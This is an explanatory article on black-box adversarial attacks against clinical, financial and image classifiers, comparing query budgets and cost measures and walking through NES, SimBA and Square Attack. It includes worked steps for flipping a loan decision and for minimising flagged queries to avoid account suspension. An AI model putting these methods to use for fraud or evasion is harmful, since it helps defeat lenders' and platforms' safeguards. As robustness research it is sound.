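# Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Clinical and Financial Classifiers: Speed and Query Budgets

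## What a black-box attack is and what the attacker can see

A black-box adversarial attack changes a machine-learning classifier's output by making a small, deliberate change to its input, without seeing the classifier's internal workings. The attacker sees only the model's answers, and sometimes not even those. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories: a chest X-ray into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", a card payment into "fraud" or "legitimate", a loan application into "approve" or "decline". Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation.

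*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first demonstrations of adversarial examples on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found efficient ways to produce adversarial examples for neural networks, but both methods needed full access to the model. Attacks that didn't need this access soon followed. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack on a remote neural network hosted by the company MetaMind. The attacker saw only the labels the network returned, and the network misclassified 84.24% of the altered inputs.

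### A loan model with two inputs

Take an invented lender whose model uses two facts about an applicant, income and existing debt, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model combines them as

z = 4 × income − 5 × debt + 0.5

and then converts z into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The result is the confidence score, here the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves applications that score 0.5 or more and declines the rest. That cut-off of 0.5 is the decision threshold, and "approve" or "decline" is the label.

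An applicant with income 0.50 and debt 0.52 has z = −0.1 and a score of 0.475, so the lender declines. Lowering the debt figure by 0.03, to 0.49, raises z to 0.05 and the score to 0.512, so the lender approves. The altered application counts as an adversarial example only if the right answer has stayed the same, meaning that the applicant is no more likely to repay than before. This is harder to check for a financial record than for a photograph, where a person can usually tell by looking.

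How far the applicant's debt figure must fall depends on the lender's cut-off as well as the model's score. At a cut-off of 0.5, this applicant's figure has to fall by 0.02, to 0.50. If the lender raised the cut-off to 0.6 without changing the model, the figure would have to fall to about 0.42, five times as far.

Classifiers with more than two categories usually produce one score per category. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the standard arrangement for neural networks, in which the scores are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the label is the category with the highest score.

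### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals. For the loan model, these are the weights 4 and −5, from which the attacker can calculate the change needed, either cutting debt by 0.02 or raising income by 0.025. In a neural network with millions of weights, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output fastest. Few outsiders have this kind of access. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

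A black-box attacker has to find the direction another way, usually by querying the target model. A query is one input sent to the model, together with the answer it returns. An attack normally has two limits. The query budget is the largest number of queries it may use on one input before it counts as failed, and the perturbation budget is the largest change it may make to that input. The form of the model's answer determines what the attacker can learn from each query.

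A score-based attack uses the scores that a classifier returns. Suppose the lender's system returns its score for "will repay". The attacker submits the same application with debt at 0.51 instead of 0.52, and the score rises from 0.475 to 0.488. The label is still "decline", but the attacker now knows that lowering debt helps, and roughly by how much. Many commercial services return scores only for the few most likely categories; *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives Google's Cloud Vision service as an example. With only two categories, this restriction makes no difference, because a score of 0.475 for "will repay" implies 0.525 for "will not".

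**The final label only.** Now the attacker submits debt figures of 0.52 and 0.51 and gets "decline" both times. The answer won't change until the figure reaches 0.50, so the attacker can't tell from the labels that 0.51 is closer to approval. Attacks under this condition are called label-only, hard-label or decision-based attacks. An attacker faces the same condition with a face-recognition tool that returns only "match" or "no match". *GuidedRay* (2026), a recent label-only method for images, assumes that the attacker has no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, scores or training data, but does have at least one genuine example of the category the attack is meant to reach. Score-based attacks are generally stronger, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), as the loan example would suggest.

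In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute, called the surrogate model, attacks it with full white-box access, and then tries the result on the real target. This can work because models built for the same task often make the same mistakes. In the strict version, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses, the attacker sends no queries to the target while building the attack, and so learns nothing from it before submitting the finished input. Suya and colleagues give the example of an attacker who writes malware to get past a victim's scanner but has no way to test it on that scanner.

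These categories overlap. The 2016 attack on MetaMind's network used a surrogate, but the attackers trained it on labels obtained from the target, so it was not a no-query attack. Papers also differ on whether transfer attacks count as black-box. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attack methods, includes them but cites a survey that treats them as a separate class.

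Besides access to the model, an attacker may have relevant data. Suya and colleagues also classify attacks by how much data the attacker starts with and how closely it resembles the target's training data. An attacker with thousands of loan records from the same population as the lender's customers can build a surrogate much more easily than one with none. Vassilev and colleagues would put this attacker in an intermediate "gray-box" class, together with attackers who know which features a model uses. They single out finance and healthcare as fields where knowing the features matters.

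*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 32.8% reported that third parties could submit inputs to their model and see the outputs but had no access to the model itself or its training data, while 25.1% gave third parties no access. Another 7.4% accepted inputs but showed no outputs, so an attacker would have to rely on adversarial examples transferred from another model. Overall, 34.6% of the replies met the conditions for a black-box attack and 4.1% those for a white-box one. These figures are useful as rough estimates but are a weak guide to lenders, because only 4.8% of the sample, or about 13 people, worked in finance and insurance. Another 15.5% worked in healthcare.

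### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label that the attacker picked in advance. Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which printed eyeglass frames fool a face-recognition system. Someone might wear such frames to go unrecognised (untargeted) or to pass as a specific other person (targeted).

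A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner observe that an untargeted attack amounts to running a targeted attack towards every wrong label and keeping the closest result. The smallest untargeted change can therefore never be larger than the smallest targeted one, and is usually smaller. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) also notes that the inputs a model assigns to one specific label tend to form a narrow, isolated set, so a search can use many queries before it gets close to them.

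Published figures also suggest that targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that RayS, a label-only method, succeeded on 94.38% of images in an untargeted test, with about 207 queries per image. In a targeted test, its success rate was below 13%, with hundreds of queries. The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a specific wrong label, because the untargeted test used CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 categories) and the targeted one used ImageNet (larger images, up to 1,000 categories). The difficulty also depends on which wrong label is the target. Carlini and Wagner report each targeted result for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one.

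The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters much less when a model has only two labels. A loan application that should be declined has just one wrong answer, so for that application the two kinds of attack are the same. "Targeted" then describes which errors the attacker wants. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending, uses the word this way for attacks that push written-off loans towards the "fully paid" class. An untargeted attack on the same model would also count as successful if it made good borrowers look bad, which few fraudsters would try to do.

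### Three ways to measure the size of a change

There are three common ways to measure how small a change to an input is, and Carlini and Wagner give the standard definitions. L0 counts how many values changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value.

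Consider a record with four values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and three different ways of altering it:

| Changes to the four values | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −0.03, +0.04, 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0, −0.05, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +0.025, +0.025, +0.025, +0.025 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

For the first row, L2 is the square root of 0.03² + 0.04², which is 0.05. All three alterations have the same L2 size. A perturbation budget that capped L∞ at 0.03 would allow only the third, and a budget of one changed value would allow only the second.

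L2 and L∞ differ much more for images, because an image has so many values. If an attacker changes each of 150,000 values by 0.01, L∞ is 0.01 and L2 is about 3.9. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures. The first change is probably invisible and the second is a visible dot, yet the first has an L2 nearly four times larger. Readers therefore need to know the measure, the number of values and the scale to interpret a perturbation size. Some papers express pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which multiplies L2 and L∞ by 255.

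Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three distance metrics matches human perception perfectly. With financial and medical records, the altered record may also be one that could not exist. For example, a record with an age of 43.7 and 0.5 mortgages may be very close to the original by L2.

### Research models, licensed software and live products

Published attacks have three kinds of target. A research model is one that the researchers trained or downloaded, usually with a public data set as its training data. Licensed software is a commercial product that the researchers test offline on their own machines. A live product is a system in use, such as a commercial cloud service. Most published figures come from research models, but some attacks have targeted live products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports targeted adversarial examples against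 Google Cloud Vision.

An attack that works on one kind of target may not work on another. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested this for transfer attacks by sending 36,000 adversarial examples, built under 180 different settings, to four live image services, from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. It compared the results with six conclusions from earlier laboratory work. One held, two held in part and three failed. For example, laboratory work had suggested that simpler surrogates produce better transfer attacks, but the study found no such consistent relation against the live services.

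Transfer attacks on the live services did poorly on average, but the services were not uniformly harder to attack than the laboratory results implied. An earlier study had found that targeted attacks almost never transfer, whereas Mao and colleagues measured success rates clearly above zero for every kind they tried. So we cannot estimate success against a live service by reducing a laboratory figure by a fixed amount. The services may also have changed in the four years since those tests.

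A live service can differ from a research model in its architecture, which may be unusual, and in having far more training data and thousands of labels, none of which the attacker knows. It can also have defences around the model. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a security system may throttle or suspend an account after inputs that it classifies as bad, which a research model never does. People may also review inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain inputs to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

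Licensed software falls between the other two. Suya and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an encrypted model runs on the attacker's own hardware and queries are unlimited and unmonitored. Success in such an offline test is stronger evidence than success on a stand-in, because the test uses the commercial model that customers run. It does not show whether the attack would get through the query limits, logging and human review at a bank or hospital that had installed the software.

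## How the speed of an attack is measured

Researchers usually measure the speed of a black-box attack in queries rather than seconds, because the number of queries depends mainly on the attack, the model and the inputs, while running time also depends on the attacker's hardware, the network and how busy the target is. *A Distributed Black-Box Adversarial Attack Based on Multi-Group Particle Swarm Optimization* (Suryanto, Kang and colleagues, 2020) treats the number of queries as a rough guide to the time needed to make an adversarial image.

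Most evaluations report the success rate at a fixed query budget and the mean or median number of queries per input. Zheng and colleagues report all three figures in their benchmark. Suppose an attack targets five loan applications with a budget of 100 queries per application. It succeeds on four, after 4, 6, 10 and 80 queries, and fails on the fifth. The success rate is 80%, and the successful attacks take a mean of 25 queries and a median of 8. The mean is more useful for calculating the total number of queries, while the median better describes a typical success.

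### Why a query count needs a perturbation budget

In the loan example, an attacker who may change the debt figure by any amount needs only one query, because the model approves when the debt is zero. If the attacker may change it by at most 0.01, altering debt alone will never succeed, because approval requires a cut of 0.02. We therefore need to know how large a change an attack was allowed to make before we can interpret its query count.

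The effect is large on images too. Zheng and colleagues varied the L∞ budget for a set of score-based attacks. At 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level pixel scale, the Parsimonious Attack succeeded on 27% of images. At 32/255, it and all but one of the other methods succeeded on every image, and the remaining method succeeded on 79%. Good and mediocre attacks can therefore have similar success rates when the perturbation budget is large.

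Many label-only attacks instead start from an input that the model already misclassifies and shrink the change step by step, so researchers report how many queries the attack needs to get the change down to a given size. That number also depends on which distance measure they use. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, a widely used label-only attack, against one ImageNet model, it needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach an L2 distance of 10 and 3,591 to reach an L∞ distance of 8/255.

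Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because papers differ in which limits an altered input must respect to count as a success. *Back in Black* (2021) gives the example of two attacks on the same type of network, with published success rates of 92.2% and 100%. The second attack isn't necessarily stronger, given these differences.

### Success against queries

An attack's speed can be shown as a curve that gives, for each number of queries, the share of inputs on which the attack has succeeded by then. A success rate at one query budget is a single point on that curve. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, give enough points to sketch several such curves. They tested their own label-only method, DPAttack, and a number of earlier ones against a standard research model (ResNet-50), using 200 ImageNet images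 per test and an L∞ limit of 0.05. The table gives success rates for the version of DPAttack that tunes itself to each image and for two of the earlier methods.

| Query budget | DPAttack | BouT | TtBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| 200 | 75.0% | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 22.5% | 67.5% |

BouT performs better than TtBA at 50 queries but worse at 1,000. The two would therefore rank differently for a live service that blocks users after 50 queries than for licensed software, which an attacker can query without limit.

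Small differences in these figures mean little. BouT's success rate was 25.5% at a budget of 500 and 22.0% at 1,000. Within a single run, a larger budget can't undo a success, so the two rates probably come from separate runs. With 200 images, chance can move a rate like this by about six percentage points either way. Larger samples give more stable results. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, the ranking of the attacks stayed the same, although results for individual images varied widely.

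### The bias from counting only successes

At a budget of 1,000 queries, BouT had a median of 8 queries and succeeded on 22.0% of the images, while DPAttack had a median of 36 and succeeded on 97.5%. Comparing only the medians would make BouT look more than four times as fast, despite its much lower success rate.

The medians are misleading because Liu and colleagues, like many researchers, calculate them over successful attacks only. BouT failed on 156 of the 200 images, so its median of 8 queries describes only the other 44. It therefore succeeded within 8 queries on only about 22 of the 200 images. Liu and colleagues point out this bias, because DPAttack succeeds on harder images that raise its average, while the average for a method that fails on those images excludes them.

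The same bias can make an attack appear to slow down when its budget rises. With a budget of 100 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 66% of images, with a mean of 31 queries. With a budget of 3,000, it succeeded on all of them, with a mean of 180. The mean rose because the larger budget let the attack succeed on harder images, which then counted toward the average, while it was no slower on the easy ones.

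*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) warns that an average over successes gives a "false sense" of attacks with low success rates, and adds an average over all images. One simple way to calculate such an average is to record every failure as having used the full budget. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does this in its supplementary results, with a budget of 10,000. If p is the success rate, m the mean over successes and B the budget, the corrected mean is

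p × m + (1 − p) × B

At a budget of 1,000 queries, the mean over successes was 184 for BouT and 131 for DPAttack. The corrected means are about 820 and 153. BouT's median changes even more, from 8 to 1,000, because an attack that fails on more than half of the inputs has a corrected median equal to the budget. DPAttack's corrected median is between 20 and 50, because it succeeded on 39.5% of images within 20 queries and on 55.0% within 50.

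The corrected mean equals the area between the success curve and the 100% line, up to the budget. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* also reports the area under the curve, which gives the same information.

Even the corrected mean makes a weak attack look faster than it is, because an attack that fails on an image after 1,000 queries might need 50,000, or might be impossible within the perturbation budget. A fair summary would give the success rate, the query and perturbation budgets, and the median number of queries over all inputs, plus the curve if there is room.

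A fraudster with hundreds of stolen card numbers, unlike a patient with one particular scan, doesn't mind which input succeeds. For such an attacker, the useful figure is the number of queries per success, which is the corrected mean divided by the success rate. With a budget of 1,000 queries, this is about 3,730 for BouT and 157 for DPAttack. With a budget of 10, BouT succeeds on only 9.5% of images but uses far fewer queries on the rest, so the figure falls to about 100. DPAttack's falls to about 64 with a budget of 50. The query budget is therefore partly the attacker's choice, and the best choice depends on how many inputs the attacker has.

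### From queries to time and money

If each query has to wait for the previous answer, an attack takes at least the number of queries multiplied by the response time. At 0.2 seconds per answer, 1,000 queries take a little over three minutes. If an app for assessing photographs of skin lesions took 2.5 minutes per answer, 1,000 queries would take about 42 hours, and 39 queries, DPAttack's median over successes at its largest budgets, would take about 98 minutes. These times are calculated, and no one has reported such an attack. DPAttack's median comes from attacks on a research model that classifies everyday objects, and the figure for a medical app may not be similar.

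An attacker can sometimes send several queries at once instead of waiting for each answer. Debenedetti and colleagues found that HopSkipJump spends 93% of its queries on single checks, most of which test random directions around one point. The checks within a batch don't depend on one another, so an attacker could in principle send them together. Suryanto and colleagues split an attack between several machines, partly to share the computing and partly so that the service would receive fewer queries from each sender. Sending queries in parallel doesn't change the total number of queries or any fee per query.

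A rate limit also sets a minimum time for an attack. The social network X allows each account 2,400 posts a day, so an attack that needed 10,000 posts from one account would continue into a fifth day even if the site responded instantly.

Query counts leave out the time the attacker's own computing takes. This matters most for transfer attacks, which may send no queries to the target before the final input. Researchers usually compare these attacks after the same number of computing steps, although a step takes much longer in some methods than in others. When Suya and colleagues gave each attack the same running time instead, some completed more steps and reached higher success rates.

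Many commercial services charge per query. At a hypothetical price of $0.002 each, 39 queries cost about 8 cents and 100,000 cost $200. The first label-only attack, from 2017, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) left some rival methods out of a test because they might have cost up to $150 per image.

Because of these prices, tests on live products tend to use fewer images, or compare fewer methods, than tests on research models. Debenedetti and colleagues note that some earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial systems used only three to five images. Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack with just one other method on commercial services.

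### When some queries cost more than others

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for attacks on security systems, since these may suspend an account over bad inputs. They call a query flagged if the model puts it in a category that the system treats as bad, whatever the input really shows. The cost of an attack is then

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

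where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts the flagged ones, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

To compare existing attacks on this measure, they ran five label-only methods against an ImageNet model, treating each image's original category as the flagged one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reduce the median change to the stated size.

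| Attack | Size of change | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

For each measure of size, the attacks rank the same whether we count all queries or only flagged ones, but the gaps between them change. Boundary Attack needs less than half as many total queries as OPT but 77% as many flagged ones.

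At least half of the queries are flagged in every case, in large part because of how these attacks search. Most of them use binary search to find the point where the model's answer changes. They test the midpoint between the original input and a misclassified one, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat. If the interval has 10,000 steps, this takes about 14 queries, of which roughly seven are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the task to finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With only one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attack can likewise start from the misclassified input and move one step at a time towards the original. Only one query is then flagged, but the attack may need 10,000 queries in all. Searching first in steps of 100 and then in single steps takes at most about 200 queries, two of them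 flagged.

Attacks redesigned along these lines made between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. OPT, one of the oldest methods, improved most, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686, which is fewer than the original versions of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump made. But its unflagged queries rose about 350-fold, to well over a million. One redesigned version of RayS reduced both kinds, making 1.77 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones than the original.

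They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of explicit images, using 200 images. To reach a median L∞ change of 32/255, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the redesigned one needed 311, with 79 flagged. By these figures, the redesigned attack does better if a flagged query counts at least about twice as much as an unflagged one. The detector imposed no penalty for flagged images. Under Facebook's published rules, which restrict an account after seven violations, the original attack would have used up about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12.

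Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that these redesigned attacks limit only flagged queries. They estimate that the redesigned HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, an attacker would lose ten accounts to 100 flagged posts. A million unflagged posts, at the daily limit of 2,400 per account, would take about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one each time the limit was reached. An attacker who waited until the next day could keep using the same account, but would need more than a year.

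Their alternative chooses the search according to the cost ratio, which is the cost of a flagged query divided by that of an unflagged one. At a ratio of 1 it is ordinary binary search, and as the ratio rises it moves more cautiously from the misclassified side. At a ratio of 1,000, ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much. They also changed how attacks choose a direction, which alone made the final perturbations about 40% smaller for the same total cost at ratios of 100 and 1,000. The gains were slight at ratios of 2 and 5.

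How much more a flagged query should count than an unflagged one depends on the system. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from the published rules of Facebook and X that the ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. It would also be high for a bank that blocks a card after one suspicious payment. There is no obvious reason to penalise a user for submitting an X-ray that a diagnostic model labels "pneumonia", so the total number of queries is probably a reasonable measure for such models.

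### Setup queries and queries per input

Some attacks use queries before they start on any particular input. An attacker might train a surrogate on labels from the target, as in the 2016 attack on MetaMind's network, and then reuse it for every later input. If S is the number of setup queries, n the number of inputs attacked and q the mean number of queries per input, with failures counted at the full budget, then

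average cost per input = S/n + q

Dividing by the success rate p gives the average cost per success, (S/n + q)/p.

Suppose a hypothetical surrogate attack needs 10,000 setup queries, then one query per input, and succeeds on 50% of inputs. It would use about 2,000 queries per success for ten inputs, but 22 for 1,000 inputs. DPAttack needed 157 queries per success in the ImageNet test. At that rate, it would use fewer queries per success than the surrogate attack for up to about 130 inputs, and more after that. Reporting only "one query per input" for the surrogate attack would leave out the setup queries that cause this difference.

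DPAttack involves the same choice on a small scale. Its self-tuning step uses about 15 queries per image on ordinary models and 25 on models trained to resist attacks, which is why the self-tuning version had no success with a budget of 5. Liu and colleagues suggest tuning on a few images and reusing the most common setting when the budget is very small. Tuning on ten images would take about 150 queries, or 0.15 per image over 1,000 images. With larger budgets, they still prefer to tune for each image.

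Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers during setup needs examples from both sides of the decision, including inputs that the target will flag. The cost formula for flagged queries therefore applies to setup as well as to the attack on each input.

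## Attacks that use the model's confidence scores

As in the loan example, the attacker can use the confidence score to see whether a small change has helped. Testing every input value this way gives an estimate of the gradient. Score-based attacks differ mainly in how many tests they run before updating the input and how they choose those tests.

### Finite differences

The most direct method raises one input value by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the two scores:

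gᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here x is the input, F is the score, and eᵢ is a change of 1 in value i only. The result, gᵢ, estimates how fast the score rises as value i rises.

Take the declined loan applicant again, with income 0.50, debt 0.52 and a score of 0.475. With h = 0.01, the attacker sends four queries:

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.4850 |
| 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.4651 |
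| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.4626 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.4875 |

The slope for income is (0.4850 − 0.4651)/0.02, or about 1.0, and the slope for debt is about −1.25. Their ratio matches that of the model's hidden weights, 4 and −5. Raising income and lowering debt by 0.012 each gives a score of 0.502, and the lender approves on the fifth query. If the lender rounded its scores to one decimal place, all four earlier answers would be 0.5 and the attacker couldn't use them to estimate the slopes.

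This method takes two queries per input value, so a loan record with 20 values needs 40. A color image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full estimate needs 536,406 queries. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* gives a 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's image service, at which the estimate would cost about $805. Each estimate is accurate only for images close to the one the attacker used, so an attack that moves in small steps needs many estimates.

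ZOO ("zeroth-order optimization"), a 2017 attack, reduces the number of queries by estimating slopes for some of the pixels and changing those before moving on to others. It uses the slopes in Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. ZOO worked for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, but *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* estimates that targeted ImageNet attacks with methods of this kind take on the order of millions of queries.

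### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, changed all the pixels at once instead of one at a time. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing optimization method. It adds random noise to the image, subtracts the same noise from the original, and compares the two scores. With m such pairs, the estimate is

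g ≈ (1/m) × Σ {[F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ} × uᵢ

where uᵢ is the i-th random direction and σ sets the strength of the noise. The part in curly brackets is the slope of the score along uᵢ. Each direction therefore counts in proportion to how much it raises the score, and a direction that lowers the score counts in reverse.

In the loan model, suppose the first random direction is +1 for income and +0.5 for debt. The slope along it is 1.0 − 0.625 = 0.375, so it contributes +0.375 for income and +0.19 for debt. The debt figure has the wrong sign, since more debt lowers the score. If the second direction is −0.5 for income and +1 for debt, the slope is −1.75, so it contributes +0.875 for income and −1.75 for debt. The two contributions average +0.63 for income and −0.78 for debt, which has the same ratio as the true gradient.

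The answer is exact here because the two directions are at right angles and the model has only two inputs. For ImageNet, the 2018 paper used 50 noisy copies (25 pairs) per estimate, which cover very few of the possible directions in an image with 268,203 values. The cosine of the angle between such an estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.01, so the two are almost at right angles. The estimate is still useful because each pair's contribution points toward the side where the score improves. The attack moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the estimated direction, trims any change that exceeds the perturbation budget, and repeats.

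*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* tested this on Inception v3, a research model, using 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target label, and an L∞ limit of 0.05. Under a cap of one million queries, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. The 2017 version reports the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries, so a minority of images took far more queries than the rest. Both versions describe the method as 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than earlier ones, but this is a rough figure. The 2018 paper made no direct comparison with ZOO, partly because ZOO measures changes by L2.

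Changes that still work after the image is rotated require many more queries. In a test on ten images, Ilyas and colleagues needed a mean of 3.78 million queries to make changes that worked 95.7% of the time after a random rotation of up to 30 degrees. They also allowed a larger change, with an L∞ limit of 0.1.

### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

The same researchers used NES in December 2017 against Google Cloud Vision, a live product that labels images. They tried to make it label a photograph of two skiers as "dog".

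For each image, the service returned up to ten labels with confidence scores. The number of labels varied, the scores did not add up to 1, and Google published no list of the several thousand possible labels. The main difficulty was that "dog" did not appear in the results for the photograph of the skiers, so the attackers had no "dog" score to raise, and small changes to the photograph would not have produced one.

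They solved this by starting with a photograph of a dog. The attack alternated between moving the image as close to the skiing photograph as it could while "dog" stayed in the returned list, and using NES to raise the "dog" score so that the image could move closer again. If a move pushed "dog" off the list, the attack tried a smaller one. It stopped when every pixel value was within 0.1 of the skiing photograph, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, followed by "dog like mammal" at 87% and "snow" at 84%.

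Neither the paper nor LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a short account by the group behind the attack, gives a query count for it. The usual figure of 20,000 is an outside estimate by Juuti, Atli and Asokan in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019). They put the number of gradient estimates at about 170, and the published code uses 100 queries for each by default, which gives 17,000 queries, not counting any other checks. They priced the whole attack at about $26.

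The attackers also ran the method on Inception v3 with only the top label and its score visible. It succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries, more than four times as many as with all the scores. The Google result is a single targeted example, so it gives no success rate. In a second, untargeted example in the 2017 version, the attackers removed the gun-related labels from a picture of a rifle by lowering the highest score among them.

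By March 2019 Google had retrained the service, and the altered skiing photograph no longer fooled it. Juuti and colleagues then attacked the same photograph in a different way, taking the gradient from about ten public models and using queries mainly to check progress. In May 2019 this took about 500 queries on average and cost roughly $0.60. In January, about 400 queries and a change half as large had been enough, so the service seems to have become harder to attack within four months.

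### Searching fewer dimensions

An attacker can reduce the number of queries by changing pixels in groups. For example, the attacker can divide a 299 × 299 image into a 30 × 30 grid of tiles and change all the pixels in a tile by the same amount. This leaves 2,700 values to set (900 tiles in three color channels), so a two-sided estimate takes 5,400 queries instead of 536,406.

Several attacks use a version of this idea. Bandits (2018) uses tiles and carries information from one gradient estimate to the next. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two others. One searches only along the main patterns of variation in a set of images. The other, AutoZOOM, trains a network that compresses images into a short code, and draws its noise from that code. A fourth approach needs no example images. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to treat the change as a sum of wave patterns,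 from broad to fine, and searches only the broad ones.

Changing an image by a broad wave pattern lowers the correct label's score more often than changing a single pixel. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* tested randomly chosen changes of both kinds on an ImageNet photograph. Adding or subtracting the change lowered the score for 98% of the wave patterns and 73% of the single pixels.

The disadvantage is that the smaller search space may contain no successful change. In the same paper's targeted tests, the attack limited to broad patterns failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image. The reduction in queries also depends on input size. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels, the broad-pattern version needed slightly more queries, with a mean of 353 against 322. A loan record with 20 fields has so few dimensions that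 an attacker would gain little by removing some.

### Keeping any change that helps

Estimating a gradient takes many queries before the attack first updates the image. Random search skips the estimate and updates the image whenever a query shows an improvement.

SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, picks a random direction that it has not used before, such as one color of one pixel. It changes the image by a fixed amount in that direction and checks the model's score for the correct label. If the score falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise, it tries the same amount in the opposite direction, and if that doesn't lower the score either, it leaves the image unchanged. Each round takes one or two queries, averaging about 1.4 to 1.5. SimBA-DCT is the same attack with broad wave patterns as the directions.

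Because the directions are all at right angles to each other, the attacker knows in advance how large the change can become. After T accepted steps of size ε, its L2 norm is ε√T. With the paper's step size of 0.2, the norm is 2 after 100 accepted steps and 4 after 400. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps for the same norm.

SimBA also did well against Google Cloud Vision, in a larger test than the 2017 one. It tried to remove the three highest-scoring labels from each of 50 random images and succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries, which would have cost at most $7.50 per image.

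Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, changes whole blocks of pixels and uses the full perturbation budget from the start. The L∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colors up or down by the maximum allowed amount, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a new random shift, up or down, for each color in it.
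3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it narrows the gap between the score of the correct label and the highest other score.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

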